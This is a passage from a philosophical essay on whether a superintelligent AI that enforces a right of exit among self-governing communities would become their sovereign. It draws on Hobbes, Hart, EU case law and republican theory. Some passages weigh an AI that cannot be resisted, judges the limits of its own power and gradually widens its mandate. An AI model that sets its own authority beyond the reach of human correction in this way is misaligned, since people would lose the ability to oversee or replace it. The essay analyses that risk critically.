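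**Rival AIs** are harder to police. The night-watchman proposal would have its AI block or audit them. Training the largest models in the 2020s takes buildings full of chips and enormous amounts of electricity, so an enforcer could find the sites without entering anyone's home. If better methods let people train such models on a few machines, the enforcer would have to inspect private buildings such as barns. Checking that a community's AI does what its owners want would not be enough, because, as Nielsen points out, an entirely obedient superintelligence could do great damage in the service of a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

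**Manipulation across borders** is the hardest to tell apart from harmless behaviour. Port Mercer's AI might study every teenager in Fallow and send each one a different film, designed to play on whatever that teenager is unhappy about. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* worries that one great power might use a superintelligence to disrupt another's culture. The commenter thinks the watchman could prevent this, but that the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence is unclear and drawing it slightly wrong might cause lock-in. Banning lies and requiring every message to name its sender would take the enforcer comparatively little judgement. To ban persuasion for being too effective, it would have to read the messages and decide how teenagers ought to make up their minds.

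**Simulated minds** make it unclear who counts as a member. Suppose a firm in Port Mercer runs 50,000 software workers and one asks to leave. The firm replies that the worker is a program that produces sentences about leaving. The worker may be a prisoner if it has experiences and is probably just property if it doesn't, but there is no agreed test for experience. Exit would mean moving its files to another computer and finding someone to pay for the power. If the firm kept a copy, the copy might be a prisoner too. The firm could also edit the worker so that it no longer wanted to leave, and an enforcer that waited for requests would never find out.

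The enforcer could inspect code or forbid anyone to create minds without permission, but either rule would require monitoring every computer powerful enough to run a mind. Either rule should also apply to the enforcer itself. Under the night-watchman proposal, the AI might settle unclear cases by simulating a panel of people to see what they would agree on. If the simulation were detailed enough, the simulated people might also have a claim to the right of exit.

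### Monitoring that reveals only violations

A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives reveals nothing about the letters inside. If the enforcer's sensors worked like that, it could watch everyone and learn almost nothing about most of them. In his 2018 talk *The future of surveillance*, Garfinkel explores how surveillance might bring more benefits without more drawbacks. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each decision-maker sees only the information they legitimately need. The night-watchman proposal considers separate AIs for biological threats, unsafe AI and diplomacy, which could also keep any one of them from seeing everything.

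Nielsen proposes working towards "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs where possible. He is optimistic because most existing systems are badly designed, which leaves obvious improvements to try. They have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among people with different motives. But this is a research aim, and he leaves the design for later.

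Some of the parts existed by 2025. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and Google has built such proofs into its digital wallet so that people can show they are over an age limit without giving their date of birth. SecureDNA, a screening service, compares encrypted orders for synthetic DNA with a list of dangerous sequences, without reading the harmless orders or disclosing the list. Both tasks are narrow and have a clear definition of a match. Computers can also process data without decrypting it, but in 2025 this was still far too slow to interpret continuous video from millions of homes. The owner of a computer could also use this technique to hide a simulated mind from an inspector.

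Even a clear definition of what is forbidden may not prevent errors or misuse. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to its cloud storage with digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images. Apple said it would learn nothing about the matches until an account had about thirty of them. Within weeks, researchers had made unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints. Critics also warned that governments could demand that other images be added to the list. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

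There is no list of fingerprints for coercion. An AI could listen in Bethel's kitchens and report only the word "violation", like the inspector whose memory is wiped after each search. But then an accused father could not see the evidence against him or explain that the AI had misunderstood a family joke. In the invented example above, about five in six flags are wrong. The enforcer could make mistakes easier to correct by keeping a sealed recording and opening it only for an appeal, but it would then be storing families' private conversations.

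The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that surveillance can chill people's liberties and gives the watcher power over the watched (abstract reproduced in Schneier, *The Dangers of Surveillance*). A monitor that actually revealed only violations would remove much of this power, because the enforcer would learn few secrets it could exploit. But the people of Bethel would have to believe that the monitor worked this way, and a superintelligence might infer a great deal from the little it did receive, such as when doors open and how much electricity a house uses. Rogaway (2015) writes that "cryptography rearranges power", and here much of that power would go to whoever wrote the list of violations.

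### Does a minimal mandate stay minimal?

Bostrom's argument supports a narrow set of prohibitions, reliably enforced, on acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as releasing a plague. Bethel, Fallow and Port Mercer would all accept that rule. But someone might start a plague in any kitchen, so an enforcer could forbid very little and still have to watch almost everything. The number of prohibitions is therefore a poor measure of how intrusive the enforcer will be.

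The prohibitions may not stay narrow either. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) distinguishes a threat, which leads directly to harm, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that make future harm possible. A marching army is a threat, while a fermenter, a crate of chips and a gifted biology student are risks. The paper warns that when security extends to risks, it can spread deeper and wider than anyone originally wanted, and that whoever defines the danger gains power. Even if the valley never changed the words "prevent mass killing", the enforcer could begin by stopping armies, go on to license laboratories, and end by deciding what Bethel's school may teach about microbes.

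People may get used to each extension of surveillance. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) reports on a citizens' panel that discussed a technique for turning fibre-optic cables into vibration sensors. Some members feared that it would become much harder to control once embedded. Others, especially in London, thought it added nothing particularly new to existing surveillance. Crime and surveillance provoked some of the strongest reactions, but members rarely made them a priority for future research.

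Some dangers have bottlenecks that the enforcer can guard without watching everyone. Bostrom's more targeted suggestions include background checks in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own machine. These rules would hardly affect Bethel. Ćirković would map possible technologies in advance, so that people could identify the dangerous ones and avoid them. His example is Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, whose characters choose which community to live in. "Tech locks" hold each community at its own level of technology, so that one tribe can crossbreed maize but not splice genes. Ćirković admits that a map that good is a long way off.

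An archipelago could adapt this idea by inspecting each community according to the equipment it has. Bethel wants neither gene synthesisers nor large computers, so it could forgo both, and the enforcer would check what comes through the gate but stay out of its homes. Port Mercer could have the machines if it let inspectors into its laboratories. The enforcer would then mostly watch communities that had chosen technology that needs watching.

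This bargain would fail if someone could make a weapon from ordinary materials alone, as in Bostrom's example of glass, metal and a battery. Nielsen thinks people will probably find such "recipes for ruin" one day if discovery continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would greatly speed this up. The enforcer would then have to watch Bethel as closely as Port Mercer, and a tech lock would have to control what people know as well as what they own.

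## Would the enforcer be the real sovereign?

An enforcer that inspects laboratories and rules on the debts of people who leave makes some of the decisions that governments usually make. Bethel's council still passes the laws on worship and alcohol, and in some years the enforcer may give it no orders. But if the two disagreed about where the council's authority ends, the enforcer would win. Philosophers have argued for 450 years about whether having the final say in such disputes makes someone sovereign.

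### Five accounts of sovereignty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty, at its core, as supreme authority within a territory. Authority is a right to command, so it takes more than force. For example, a bandit who controls the only bridge into a valley has power over everyone who crosses it but no right to command them.

In 1576, during a civil war between Catholics and Calvinists, the French jurist Jean Bodin argued that only a single supreme power, under God's law but above all human law, could hold a divided country together. He also argued that a lieutenant, who exercises power on another's behalf, is not sovereign even if he serves for life, because whoever appointed him keeps the authority. For Bodin, then, it would matter whether the communities had lent the enforcer its power or given it away.

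Thomas Hobbes, who also wrote during a civil war, imagined people agreeing with one another to obey a ruler. The ruler makes no promise to them, so he cannot break one, and no judge has authority to decide a claim that he did. In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that "whosoever has right to the end has right to the means". A sovereign's end is peace, so he must judge what peace requires. From this Hobbes derives the power to set property rules, settle every dispute, command the army and decide which doctrines people may teach. He thought these powers could not be separated, because a judge without an army cannot enforce his judgments.

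Hobbes's list is uncomfortably close to the powers that an enforcer of exit seems to need. The enforcer has to decide what leavers own, settle their quarrels with the community, and perhaps send a teacher into the school. But Hobbes's principle is too strong. The job of guarding a house does not give someone the right to search the neighbours' homes, even if that would make the house safer. His conclusion follows only if nobody else can judge which means are acceptable.

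The nineteenth-century English lawyer John Austin defined a sovereign as a person or group whom most of a society habitually obeys, and who habitually obeys nobody else. The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened his 1922 book with the line "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", meaning that the sovereign is whoever can set the ordinary law aside in an emergency. Schmitt later supported the Nazi regime, which used emergency powers of the kind he had recommended.

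The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected Austin's account. *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), describes an imaginary king called Rex, whose people have obeyed him for years. When he dies, nobody has yet obeyed his son, so a habit of obedience cannot explain the son's right to rule. The people must accept a rule about who may make law, and that rule can also restrict what the lawmaker may do. Suppose they accept that no law of Rex's may allow imprisonment without trial. If he issues a law that allows it, the law is invalid and the courts will ignore it, even though he has not disobeyed a superior. Rex can therefore be the highest lawmaker in the country and still have legal limits on his power.

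### Who decides where the enforcer's power ends?

Hart's limits work because somebody other than Rex applies them. Suppose the framework voids any order about what Bethel teaches about God, and the enforcer tells Bethel's school to stop teaching that people who leave will go to hell. Bethel calls this a void order about religion, while the enforcer calls it a valid order against threats. Rex would need judges and jailers to carry out a disputed order, and they could refuse. If the enforcer is its own judge and jailer, the limit restrains it only when it agrees that it has gone too far.

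German lawyers call the power to rule on the limits of one's own power *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. Most courts have a modest form of it, because a judge must decide whether a case belongs in her court before she can hear it. The power matters much more when nobody can review her decision.

A right to amend the mandate may not solve this, because somebody has to run the amendment procedure. Suppose two-thirds of the valley's communities can change the mandate. Bethel and Fallow vote to end the enforcer's school lessons, Port Mercer votes against, and the change passes by two votes to one. Then forty people camped by the river claim to be a fourth community and also vote against. If the enforcer counts them, the change has only half the votes and fails. Even if the enforcer had excellent reasons for counting the camp, it would be deciding whether to keep one of its own powers.

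### The argument in four premises

The case for calling the enforcer sovereign runs as follows.

1. "Exit", "coercion" and "harm to others" need interpretation.
2. The enforcer's interpretation is final.
3. No one can resist the enforcer, and it prevents rivals from arising.
4. No community can leave the framework.

Therefore the enforcer is sovereign, however rarely it acts.

**The first premise** is hard to deny. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, another chapter of Hart's book, explains that law has to speak of general classes of people and acts, and relies on a widespread ability to recognise what belongs in each. His example, a rule against taking vehicles into a park, plainly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. Similarly, a locked gate plainly prevents exit, but a sermon about hell may or may not. Nora's departure from Fallow raised several such questions.

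The founders could try to avoid the need for interpretation by writing that anyone who walks through the gate has left, and that nobody may touch her on the way. But Bethel could obey that rule exactly and still make leaving difficult by moving the gate forty miles from the nearest house. Because precise rules are easy to evade, any framework that works will need some flexible ones, which leave decisions to whoever applies them. Every legal system requires this kind of interpretation, though, and a traffic court can interpret the law without being sovereign.

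The second premise is more open to dispute. Hobbes warned that a crafty interpreter could give a law a meaning its author never intended, and so become the legislator. Hart was less worried. He accepted that judges make some new rules at the margins, but, according to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, he denied that this turns law into "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. A referee's final decision can still be wrong, and the players can tell because they know the rules too. Pehar (2014), in *Ambiguity, Leviathan, and the Question of Ultimate Interpreter*, goes further and argues against the very idea that a limited, appointed or elected body can be the ultimate interpreter.

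These are good reasons to think "exit" would not simply mean whatever the enforcer said. If it declared that a woman locked in a cellar had left Bethel, everyone in the valley would know it was wrong, but they might be unable to do anything about it. Players can end a match by abandoning a referee who keeps making absurd decisions, but the people of Bethel could not end the enforcer's authority by refusing to accept its decisions.

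A final interpretation can also be overridden by amending the text. In 1793 the US Supreme Court allowed a citizen of South Carolina to sue the state of Georgia. Within two years the states had ratified a constitutional amendment against such suits. The Court had final authority to interpret the constitution but could not stop it from being amended. If the communities could change the mandate as effectively, and somebody other than the enforcer counted the votes, the second premise would be false.

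**The third premise** separates an AI from human institutions more than the other premises do. Supreme courts usually command no soldiers, and generals usually follow law that others decide. A superintelligent enforcer could have both final authority and the force to impose its decisions, which is the combination Hobbes wanted. The Sysop fits the premise completely and the night-watchman AI comes close, but UniGov does not fit because its army is borrowed.

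Irresistible force alone would not make an enforcer sovereign. Tegmark's Gatekeeper, for example, would leave property, worship and war to humans, so it would be sovereign over AI research at most.

The fourth premise follows from the purpose of an archipelago, because a community that could secede at will could also trap its members. The enforcer could be sovereign without this premise, just as France is sovereign over its residents even though they may emigrate. But the premise removes the communities' last bargaining threat. If Fallow, Port Mercer and Bethel could all withdraw from the framework, the enforcer would have a reason to interpret its mandate in a way they could accept.

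The different accounts of sovereignty give different answers when all four premises hold.

| Account | What makes someone sovereign | Is the enforcer sovereign? |
|---|---|---|
| Bodin | Holding supreme power in one's own right | Yes, unless it still holds the power on the communities' behalf |
| Hobbes | Judging what peace requires and commanding the force to secure it | Yes, and over every subject |
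| Austin | Receiving habitual obedience and giving none | Yes, unless it habitually follows somebody's instructions |
| Schmitt | Deciding when the ordinary rules stop applying | Yes, if it may suspend the framework |
| Hart | Hart replaces the sovereign with accepted rules that give and limit authority | It may have supreme but limited authority |

Austin's definition fits a seldom-used enforcer badly. People in Bethel obey their council every day and might hear nothing from the enforcer for years. Most of them never wanted to lock anyone in, and Hart asks what it means to obey an order to do what one would have done anyway. Austin's test also relies on habits, which are a poor guide to what a much stronger party could do if it changed its mind. An enforcer that carried out every instruction from an assembly of the communities would habitually obey it, so the assembly would count as sovereign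 even if the enforcer could start ignoring it tomorrow.

By Schmitt's test, whether the enforcer is sovereign depends on the emergency clause. Suppose plague breaks out in Fallow and anyone who leaves may spread it. If the enforcer can close the gates on its own authority, it can suspend the right of exit it exists to protect. If only an assembly can declare an emergency, the assembly has that power instead, but the plague may reach Port Mercer before the delegates meet.

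Hart's account seems the best of the five for describing human law, because it explains how a government can be supreme and limited at once. But it is harder to apply to the valley. Hart allowed that a legal system could survive if only its officials accepted its rules and everyone else merely obeyed. He compared such a society to sheep, which might end up in the slaughterhouse. Under a superintelligence, the enforcer might be the only official.

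None of this requires the enforcer to be sovereign over everything. Ford (1998), in *Sovereignty*, notes that the traditional view of sovereign authority as absolute, perpetual and indivisible is hard to reconcile with how states work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, members of the European Union are sovereign over defence but not over trade. In the same way, Bethel could be supreme over worship and the enforcer over exit. But if the enforcer alone decided which disputes were about exit, it could reduce Bethel's share of sovereignty by counting more disputes as being about exit.

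### How a right to move reached family law

The European Union gives some evidence about whether such lines stay fixed. Its members govern themselves under common rules that let their citizens move between them, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets those rules. The members kept control of marriage and the family, but over six decades the right to move came to affect both.

The Court first had to establish that its rulings counted inside the member states. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), a Dutch company objected to a higher customs duty on a chemical it imported from West Germany. The founding treaty barred states from raising such duties, but it did not specify whether a private company could rely on this ban in a national court. Three of the six governments argued against the company, but the Court ruled that it could rely on the ban. A year later, in *Costa v ENEL* (1964), an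 Italian who opposed the nationalisation of the electricity industry refused to pay a small bill. The Court used the case to hold that European law overrides national law, even national law passed later, although the treaty did not specify this either.

Both cases gave ordinary people a way to use European law against their own governments, though neither concerned families. The American lawyer Eric Stein observed in 1981 that the Court had built something like a federal constitution while politicians and the press paid it little attention.

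The governments themselves then widened the right to move. In the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, they made all their nationals citizens of the Union, with a right to live in any member state. In *Zambrano* (2011), the Court applied this citizenship to two young Belgian children who had never left Belgium. Their parents were Colombian, and Belgium had refused the father permission to live and work there. The Court reasoned that if the parents had to go, the children would have to leave the Union with them and would lose the substance of their rights as citizens. Belgium therefore had to let the father stay.

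*Coman* (2018) concerned a Romanian man who had married an American man in Brussels and wanted to bring him home. Romania does not recognise same-sex marriage. The Court held that the word "spouse" in the law on free movement covers a same-sex husband, so Romania had to let the American live there, but it had to recognise the marriage only for that purpose.

In November 2025 the Court went further and required Poland to recognise a same-sex marriage from Germany for the purposes of European law. Two Polish citizens had married in Berlin in 2018, and Poland refused to enter the marriage in its civil register because Polish law does not allow same-sex marriage. According to Law & Religion UK's *Inter-state recognition of same-sex marriage in EU law*, the couple were still living in Germany when the Polish court referred the case, and only intended to move. The Court of Justice of the European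 Union reasoned in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-713/23* (2025) that people who build a family life in one member state must be able to continue it when they go home, and that Poland's refusal would force the couple to live as if they were single. Poland may choose how to recognise the marriage, but because the register is the only method it offers, it must open the register to same-sex couples on equal terms.

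Each of these steps is reasonable. A right to move is worth much less to a couple whose marriage stops being recognized at the border, just as a right of exit is worth less to a Hutterite who leaves with nothing. But the effects of these steps accumulate. Suppose Miriam marries a woman in Port Mercer, and the two return to Bethel to nurse Miriam's grandfather. Under the Court's reasoning, Bethel could still refuse to hold such weddings, but its clerk would have to record this one in the town's marriage register.

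The Court said that its ruling did not undermine Poland's national identity, because Poland would not have to introduce same-sex marriage. That may well be right, though many Poles would disagree. The treaties require the EU to respect each member's national identity, so the Court was also deciding how far that requirement limited its own power.

### When members pushed back

The Court's reach has sometimes shrunk as well as grown. Earlier rulings had made it easier for citizens who moved abroad to claim support, but in *Dano* (2014) the Court let Germany refuse basic benefits to a Romanian woman in Leipzig who was not looking for work. Legal scholars disagree about whether the judges were responding to public anger over "benefit tourism" or just applying legislation that the governments had passed in 2004. Either way, the ruling greatly weakened the right of people without money to settle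 abroad.

Governments can also overrule the Court by changing the treaties. After the Court classified abortion as a service in 1991, Ireland obtained a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that shielded its constitutional ban from European law.

Germany's Constitutional Court has challenged the Luxembourg court more directly. It maintains that the member states gave the Union limited powers, and that it may check whether the Union has exceeded them. In 2020 it ruled that the European Central Bank (ECB) had failed to justify a huge bond-buying programme, and that the Luxembourg court had exceeded its own powers by approving it. It ordered Germany's central bank to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB properly justified the programme. The ECB released documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The European Commission opened proceedings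 against Germany in 2021, then dropped them after Germany gave assurances that it respected the primacy of European law.

Both courts still claim the last word, but so far this has not led to the collapse or civil war that Bodin and Hobbes would have expected. Two authorities can evidently disagree for decades about who is supreme if each has something to lose from forcing an answer.

Brexit is the strongest counter-evidence. British voters chose to leave the Union in 2016, partly because they wanted to end free movement, and the country left in January 2020. No army tried to stop it. The Court had ruled in 2018 that Britain could cancel its departure without asking the other members, which made withdrawal less risky. But when Britain left, its citizens, including the 48 per cent of voters who had chosen to remain, lost their general right to live and work in 27 other countries. People who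 had already moved kept many of their rights under a special agreement.

### Where the comparison with an AI fails

Almost everything that restrained the European Court depends on members who can resist or leave. The Court relies on national judges to send it cases and, having no police, on national officials to carry out its rulings. Three years after *Coman*, the European Parliament was still complaining that Romania had not complied. National governments appoint the judges for renewable six-year terms and can rewrite the treaties if they all agree. The third and fourth premises remove most of these restraints. The enforcer would not face elections and Bethel could not leave, so *Dano* and Brexit are weak grounds for expecting an AI's mandate to stay within bounds.

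The growth may not carry over to an archipelago either. The Union's treaties call for an "ever closer union", and its members repeatedly voted to give it more to do. An archipelago's founders would presumably write the opposite, and they could try to train an AI to read its mandate narrowly. Judges may also enjoy sitting on a more important court, and an AI might have no such motive. But ambition explains only part of what happened in Europe. Any judge hearing the case of the two men from Berlin would have had to choose between Poland's marriage law and the men's freedom to live there as a couple. An enforcer that always chose the narrow reading would keep its mandate small, but it would leave people like them without help.

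European law also differs in guaranteeing entry as well as exit, so it has to regulate how Poland treats people who arrive. An archipelago mostly guarantees exit and lets each community decide whom to admit. Bethel could avoid the question of Miriam's marriage by refusing to let her wife move in. The enforcer would have less reason to interfere with the communities people move to and more reason to interfere with those they leave, over matters such as debts, schooling and custody.

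An AI's mandate could also grow much faster. The Court took 62 years to go from ruling on a customs duty to ruling on Poland's marriage register, and it published its reasons along the way, so lawyers, voters and other courts had time to object. An enforcer that settled a thousand claims a day might extend its mandate as far in a few months, through decisions too small and numerous for anyone in Bethel to follow.

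## Do communities rule themselves under an enforcer that never abuses its power?

Suppose the enforcer's mandate never grows. For two hundred years, the AI reads its instructions as the founders meant them, occasionally opens a gate for someone who wants to leave, and gives Bethel's council no other order. Nobody alive can remember a dispute. If freedom means being left alone, Bethel is about as free as a town can be. But an older tradition holds that freedom means having no master, and two hundred years of restraint do little to show that Bethel has none.

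### The kindly master

Roman writers contrasted the free citizen with the slave, including the slave whose master never punished him. Such a slave did as he liked only because his master let him. Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, revived this idea of freedom as "anti-power" in 1996 and a year later renamed it freedom as non-domination. In an interview with Persuasion, he explains that freedom in the Roman view meant not having a "boss".

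Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts by defining domination in a single choice. Someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent dominates a person in that choice if it can interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. The domination becomes clearly objectionable when it extends to the person's basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time, so she speaks only with the employer's permission.

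Nobody can have complete protection from everyone else, so Pettit asks only for enough to pass his "eyeball test". People should be able to look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. A rich man's neighbours might pass this test if they would shun him for bullying anyone. But the people of the valley could not shun, sue or outvote an enforcer that needs nothing from them.

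The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a case closer to an archipelago. An empire denies its colonists any political rights but mostly ignores them. They win independence, and their own government passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom is non-interference, independence has made them less free, which most people find hard to believe. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that a power able to take one penny from the American colonists could also take their last. Bethel's council is in the same position as the colonists before independence.

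William Paley objected in 1785 that this kind of freedom is just security against interference under a more obscure name. If the AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of ever oppressing Bethel, it is hard to say what else Bethel needs. Republicans answer that an exceptionally kind master can make people secure, but the proper aim is to reduce his power over them. With human masters, security is hard to achieve without reducing their power, because kind men change their minds or leave their slaves to cruel sons. An AI with perfectly stable values could provide security while keeping its power, and republicans would then have to say that something is wrong even though the AI will never abuse that power. This is less strange than it sounds, because a woman of forty might well resent her mother's power to cancel any of her decisions, even if she was sure her mother would never use it.

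### A ruler that outranks nobody

The American philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that republicans object to the wrong thing. As Pettit reports the argument in Kolodny's 2023 book, *The Pecking Order*, possible interference by any group that could form is enough for domination, so everybody is always dominated. Miriam's neighbours could always band together against her, whatever the law is, so she would be dominated with or without the enforcer.

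Pettit replies that such a group might form, and that this is a risk, but that no agent yet has power over her. By contrast, suppose a stranger walks into a café full of racists, each of whom knows that the others would back him if he told the stranger to get out. That group has power over the stranger before anyone speaks. The enforcer resembles the group in the café, since it already exists and knows what it can do. So Pettit's distinction, if it holds, explains why the enforcer's power differs from the ordinary dangers of having neighbours.

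Kolodny's own complaint is about subordination, which means being ranked below another person in a social hierarchy. He holds that only natural persons can be ranked this way, and calls it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. A state can still subordinate people through its officials, since he says that the state without "the robes and badges" is just other people.

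Kolodny's argument concerns states, but it seems to favour an AI enforcer over a human one. UniGov has commanders, teachers and clerks, any of whom might look down on Miriam. Behind an AI there may be nobody, and no family in the valley would gain standing from a cousin in the guards. Kolodny's test of equal influence asks whether each person has as much opportunity as anyone else to affect how those in power use it. An enforcer that ignored everybody would pass, because everyone's influence would be zero. (Kolodny leaves open whether this test is necessary at all.)

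This is an advantage, since much of what people hate about being governed comes from the people who govern. The advantage would disappear if engineers in Port Mercer could retrain the AI, because they would then outrank everyone. But even without such engineers, the valley's residents would be equal only in the way that passengers on a driverless train are. Pettit draws a similar distinction when he discusses Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald regretted his legal power over his wife and never used it, he might no longer subordinate her, but he would still have the power.

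### Is a power that cannot misbehave a master?

A defender of the enforcer might accept the republican ideal but deny that it applies to this AI, because the AI would never choose to act outside its mandate, whereas a master can whip his slave whenever he likes. Republicans object only to arbitrary power, but they disagree about what makes power arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main answers.

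On the procedural answer, power is not arbitrary if rules that everyone knows reliably control it, even when circumstances change. The enforcer might pass this test. It would have to use discretion in deciding what counts as coercion, but discretion need not be arbitrary. The US Federal Reserve, for example, has a lot of discretion but is bound by publicly known goals and limits on its methods. It is harder to say whether an AI's own character counts as a rule that controls it. Pettit asks what an agent could do if its will turned hostile, however unlikely that is. By that test, training the AI well makes it a better master for the valley, but only something outside its will could make it less of a master.

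On the democratic answer, power is not arbitrary if the people under it control it. Pettit's example is Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he is following her instructions, and she can have the key back tomorrow. The valley's founders might be in Andrea's position with the enforcer they created, but their grandchildren would be bound by instructions they never gave. The enforcer's power over the grandchildren would be non-arbitrary only if they could end the arrangement too.

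The democratic answer fits self-rule better, because a town could follow excellent rules without ruling itself if it had no part in making them. This answer also requires that each generation be able to renew or withdraw the enforcer's instructions, a power that the enforcer's good behaviour can't give them. Whether anyone could design an AI that allows this and is still strong enough to do its job is a separate, practical question.

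### Rules that work like gravity

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) suggests a way for a superintelligence to improve people's lives without running them. It starts from the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. The usual justification for this principle is that people can plan their lives only if they can predict how courts will rule.

His main example is an AI that wants a man to have at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that he will earn $999,750 and gives him $250. Although the gift is small, the man's work makes no difference to what he ends up with, because the AI would have given him the whole million if he had done nothing. If the AI instead gave him a flat million regardless of what he earned, it would help him four thousand times as much and still leave more of his life up to him, because every dollar he earned would add to his total.

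An enforcer could make the same mistake with communities. Suppose it wants Fallow to have at least 500 members and each year finds just enough recruits to keep it there. Fallow's council could ban music and sell the dairy, and the town would still have 500 members next spring. If the enforcer instead gave every community the same land and yearly grant, it might spend far more, but the council's decisions would affect the town's membership. Guaranteeing that no community will ever fail can therefore weaken self-rule even if the enforcer prohibits nothing.

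Yudkowsky's solution is a world with better background rules and no "meddling gods". The rules would be stable and easy enough to understand, and they would make no exceptions for individuals. People would treat them as they treat gravity when they build aeroplanes, by learning how it works and designing accordingly. He presents this as the minimum that any other solution should match. He thinks modern legal systems fall short of it because no one can know all the regulations. A commenter on the essay proposes that the entire law should be short enough for one person to read in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

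Part of the enforcer's mandate could work like a law of nature. If no gate in the valley could hold back an adult who wanted to walk through it, Bethel would treat that much as it treats the weather. A ban on coercing people to stay is different, because somebody has to judge whether words are a threat or a sermon. A reader of *Free to Optimize* made the general point that the improvements people want tend to involve complicated human matters, so the rules might need an intelligence to apply them. People would then be living under an alien mind that presented itself as a law of nature. The reader thought it might be better for such a mind to seem like a person, since humans are good at reasoning about persons.

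A reply in the same discussion points out that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict them because judges think much as they do. A mind much smarter than ours would be harder to predict. An enforcer that has to judge could reduce this problem by publishing its rulings and following them, so that Fallow would know what the next trained electrician would owe if she left. But the enforcer would then have to follow its mistaken rulings too, or become less predictable.

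Predictable rule also falls short of the freedom that republican theorists want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less and less. His life improves, but he is no freer. Rules that an AI maintains can dominate people in a way that gravity cannot, because someone chose the rules and someone could change them.

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, makes a similar point with Pre-Emptopolis, an imaginary online world whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Residents cannot steal or hit anyone, so they need no police and have no laws to obey. Yet it still makes sense to ask what gave the designers the right to decide what is possible. Lazar thinks this question is more pressing here than under ordinary law, because a rule built into the world is easy to overlook and hard to challenge. Law usually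 works only if people know about it, and they can break it publicly in protest. Bethel's elders could never lock the gate in protest. Few people would object to that, but the same method could enforce rules that people have good reason to protest.

### Two things that self-rule can mean

Bethel has self-rule over its own affairs if its decisions about worship, property and schooling take effect and shape what happens to the town. It has self-rule over the framework if it helps decide the rules that bind everyone, such as what counts as coercion, what leavers owe, and when to replace the enforcer.

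A community can run its own affairs without a say in the laws above it, or have a say in those laws without full control of its own affairs. For centuries the Ottoman Empire let its Christian and Jewish communities run their own courts for marriage and similar matters, although they had no vote on the sultan's laws. Poland helps to make European law but still had to change its marriage register. The quiet enforcer puts Bethel in the same position as the Ottoman communities. The proposal in *Free to Optimize* would do the same if it worked perfectly, because people would control their own lives under rules that something else had written.

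Many communities would probably accept this. In an archipelago of 300 communities, Bethel's vote on the framework would rarely decide anything, while its control over worship affects its members every week. But the framework defines which affairs count as Bethel's own, so without a say in it, Bethel could lose some of that control and have nowhere to object.

### Can leaving replace a vote?

Moldbug's Patchwork gives residents exit but no voice. Kevin Carson's *Exit and Voice*, written from an anarchist position, argues that exit alone cannot make people free. Workplaces, shared houses and power grids each need a single policy, and somebody has to set it. If the people there have no say, the owner decides and they can submit or leave. Carson does not reject exit, and he accepts that getting around a bad policy often takes less effort than changing it, but he argues that people also need a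 say where they live now.

Exit can even weaken the say people already have. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which kept giving poor service despite losing long-distance freight to lorries. The government covered the railways' losses, so losing customers did them little harm, and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained most.

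The same thing could happen in Bethel. Suppose 1,000 adults are to vote on letting women sit on the council, with 520 in favour and 480 against. Before the vote, the enforcer offers free passage, and the 60 keenest reformers leave for Port Mercer. The reform now fails by 480 to 460. The remaining 460 supporters must live under a rule that most of the original town wanted to change, and the next attempt will be harder without their boldest allies. The elders might gladly pay for reformers to leave. Hirschman noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

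Exit can sometimes strengthen voice instead. When thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary in 1989, their departure helped set off mass protests at home. Some demonstrators in Leipzig chanted that they wanted to leave, and others soon answered that they were staying. Hirschman then revised his theory to accept that exit and voice could grow together. The effect depends on whether those in charge fear losing the people who leave. East Germany's government was losing workers it needed and could no longer pretend that its people were content, while Bethel's elders would lose people they regarded as a nuisance.

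Robert Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017) defends exit on republican grounds, arguing that competition can prevent domination much as the rule of law does. An employer with many competitors cannot impose whatever terms he likes, because his workers will go elsewhere. Taylor applies the argument to marriages, workplaces and local governments, and wants an active state that makes leaving affordable. His argument fits Pettit's definition well, since someone who can easily escape a power is less exposed to it. It also answers part of Carson's complaint. If Miriam could easily move to a good town, Bethel's council would have little power over her even if she had no vote.

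The defence works only where there is competition. Residents of the archipelago can choose among many communities, but they all live under one enforcer and cannot choose another framework. The enforcer could therefore do everything Taylor asks of a government and free people from every local master, yet still be as much their master as before.

Lazar argues that ease of exit cannot justify power even where there are alternatives. He is writing about digital platforms, and gives three reasons.

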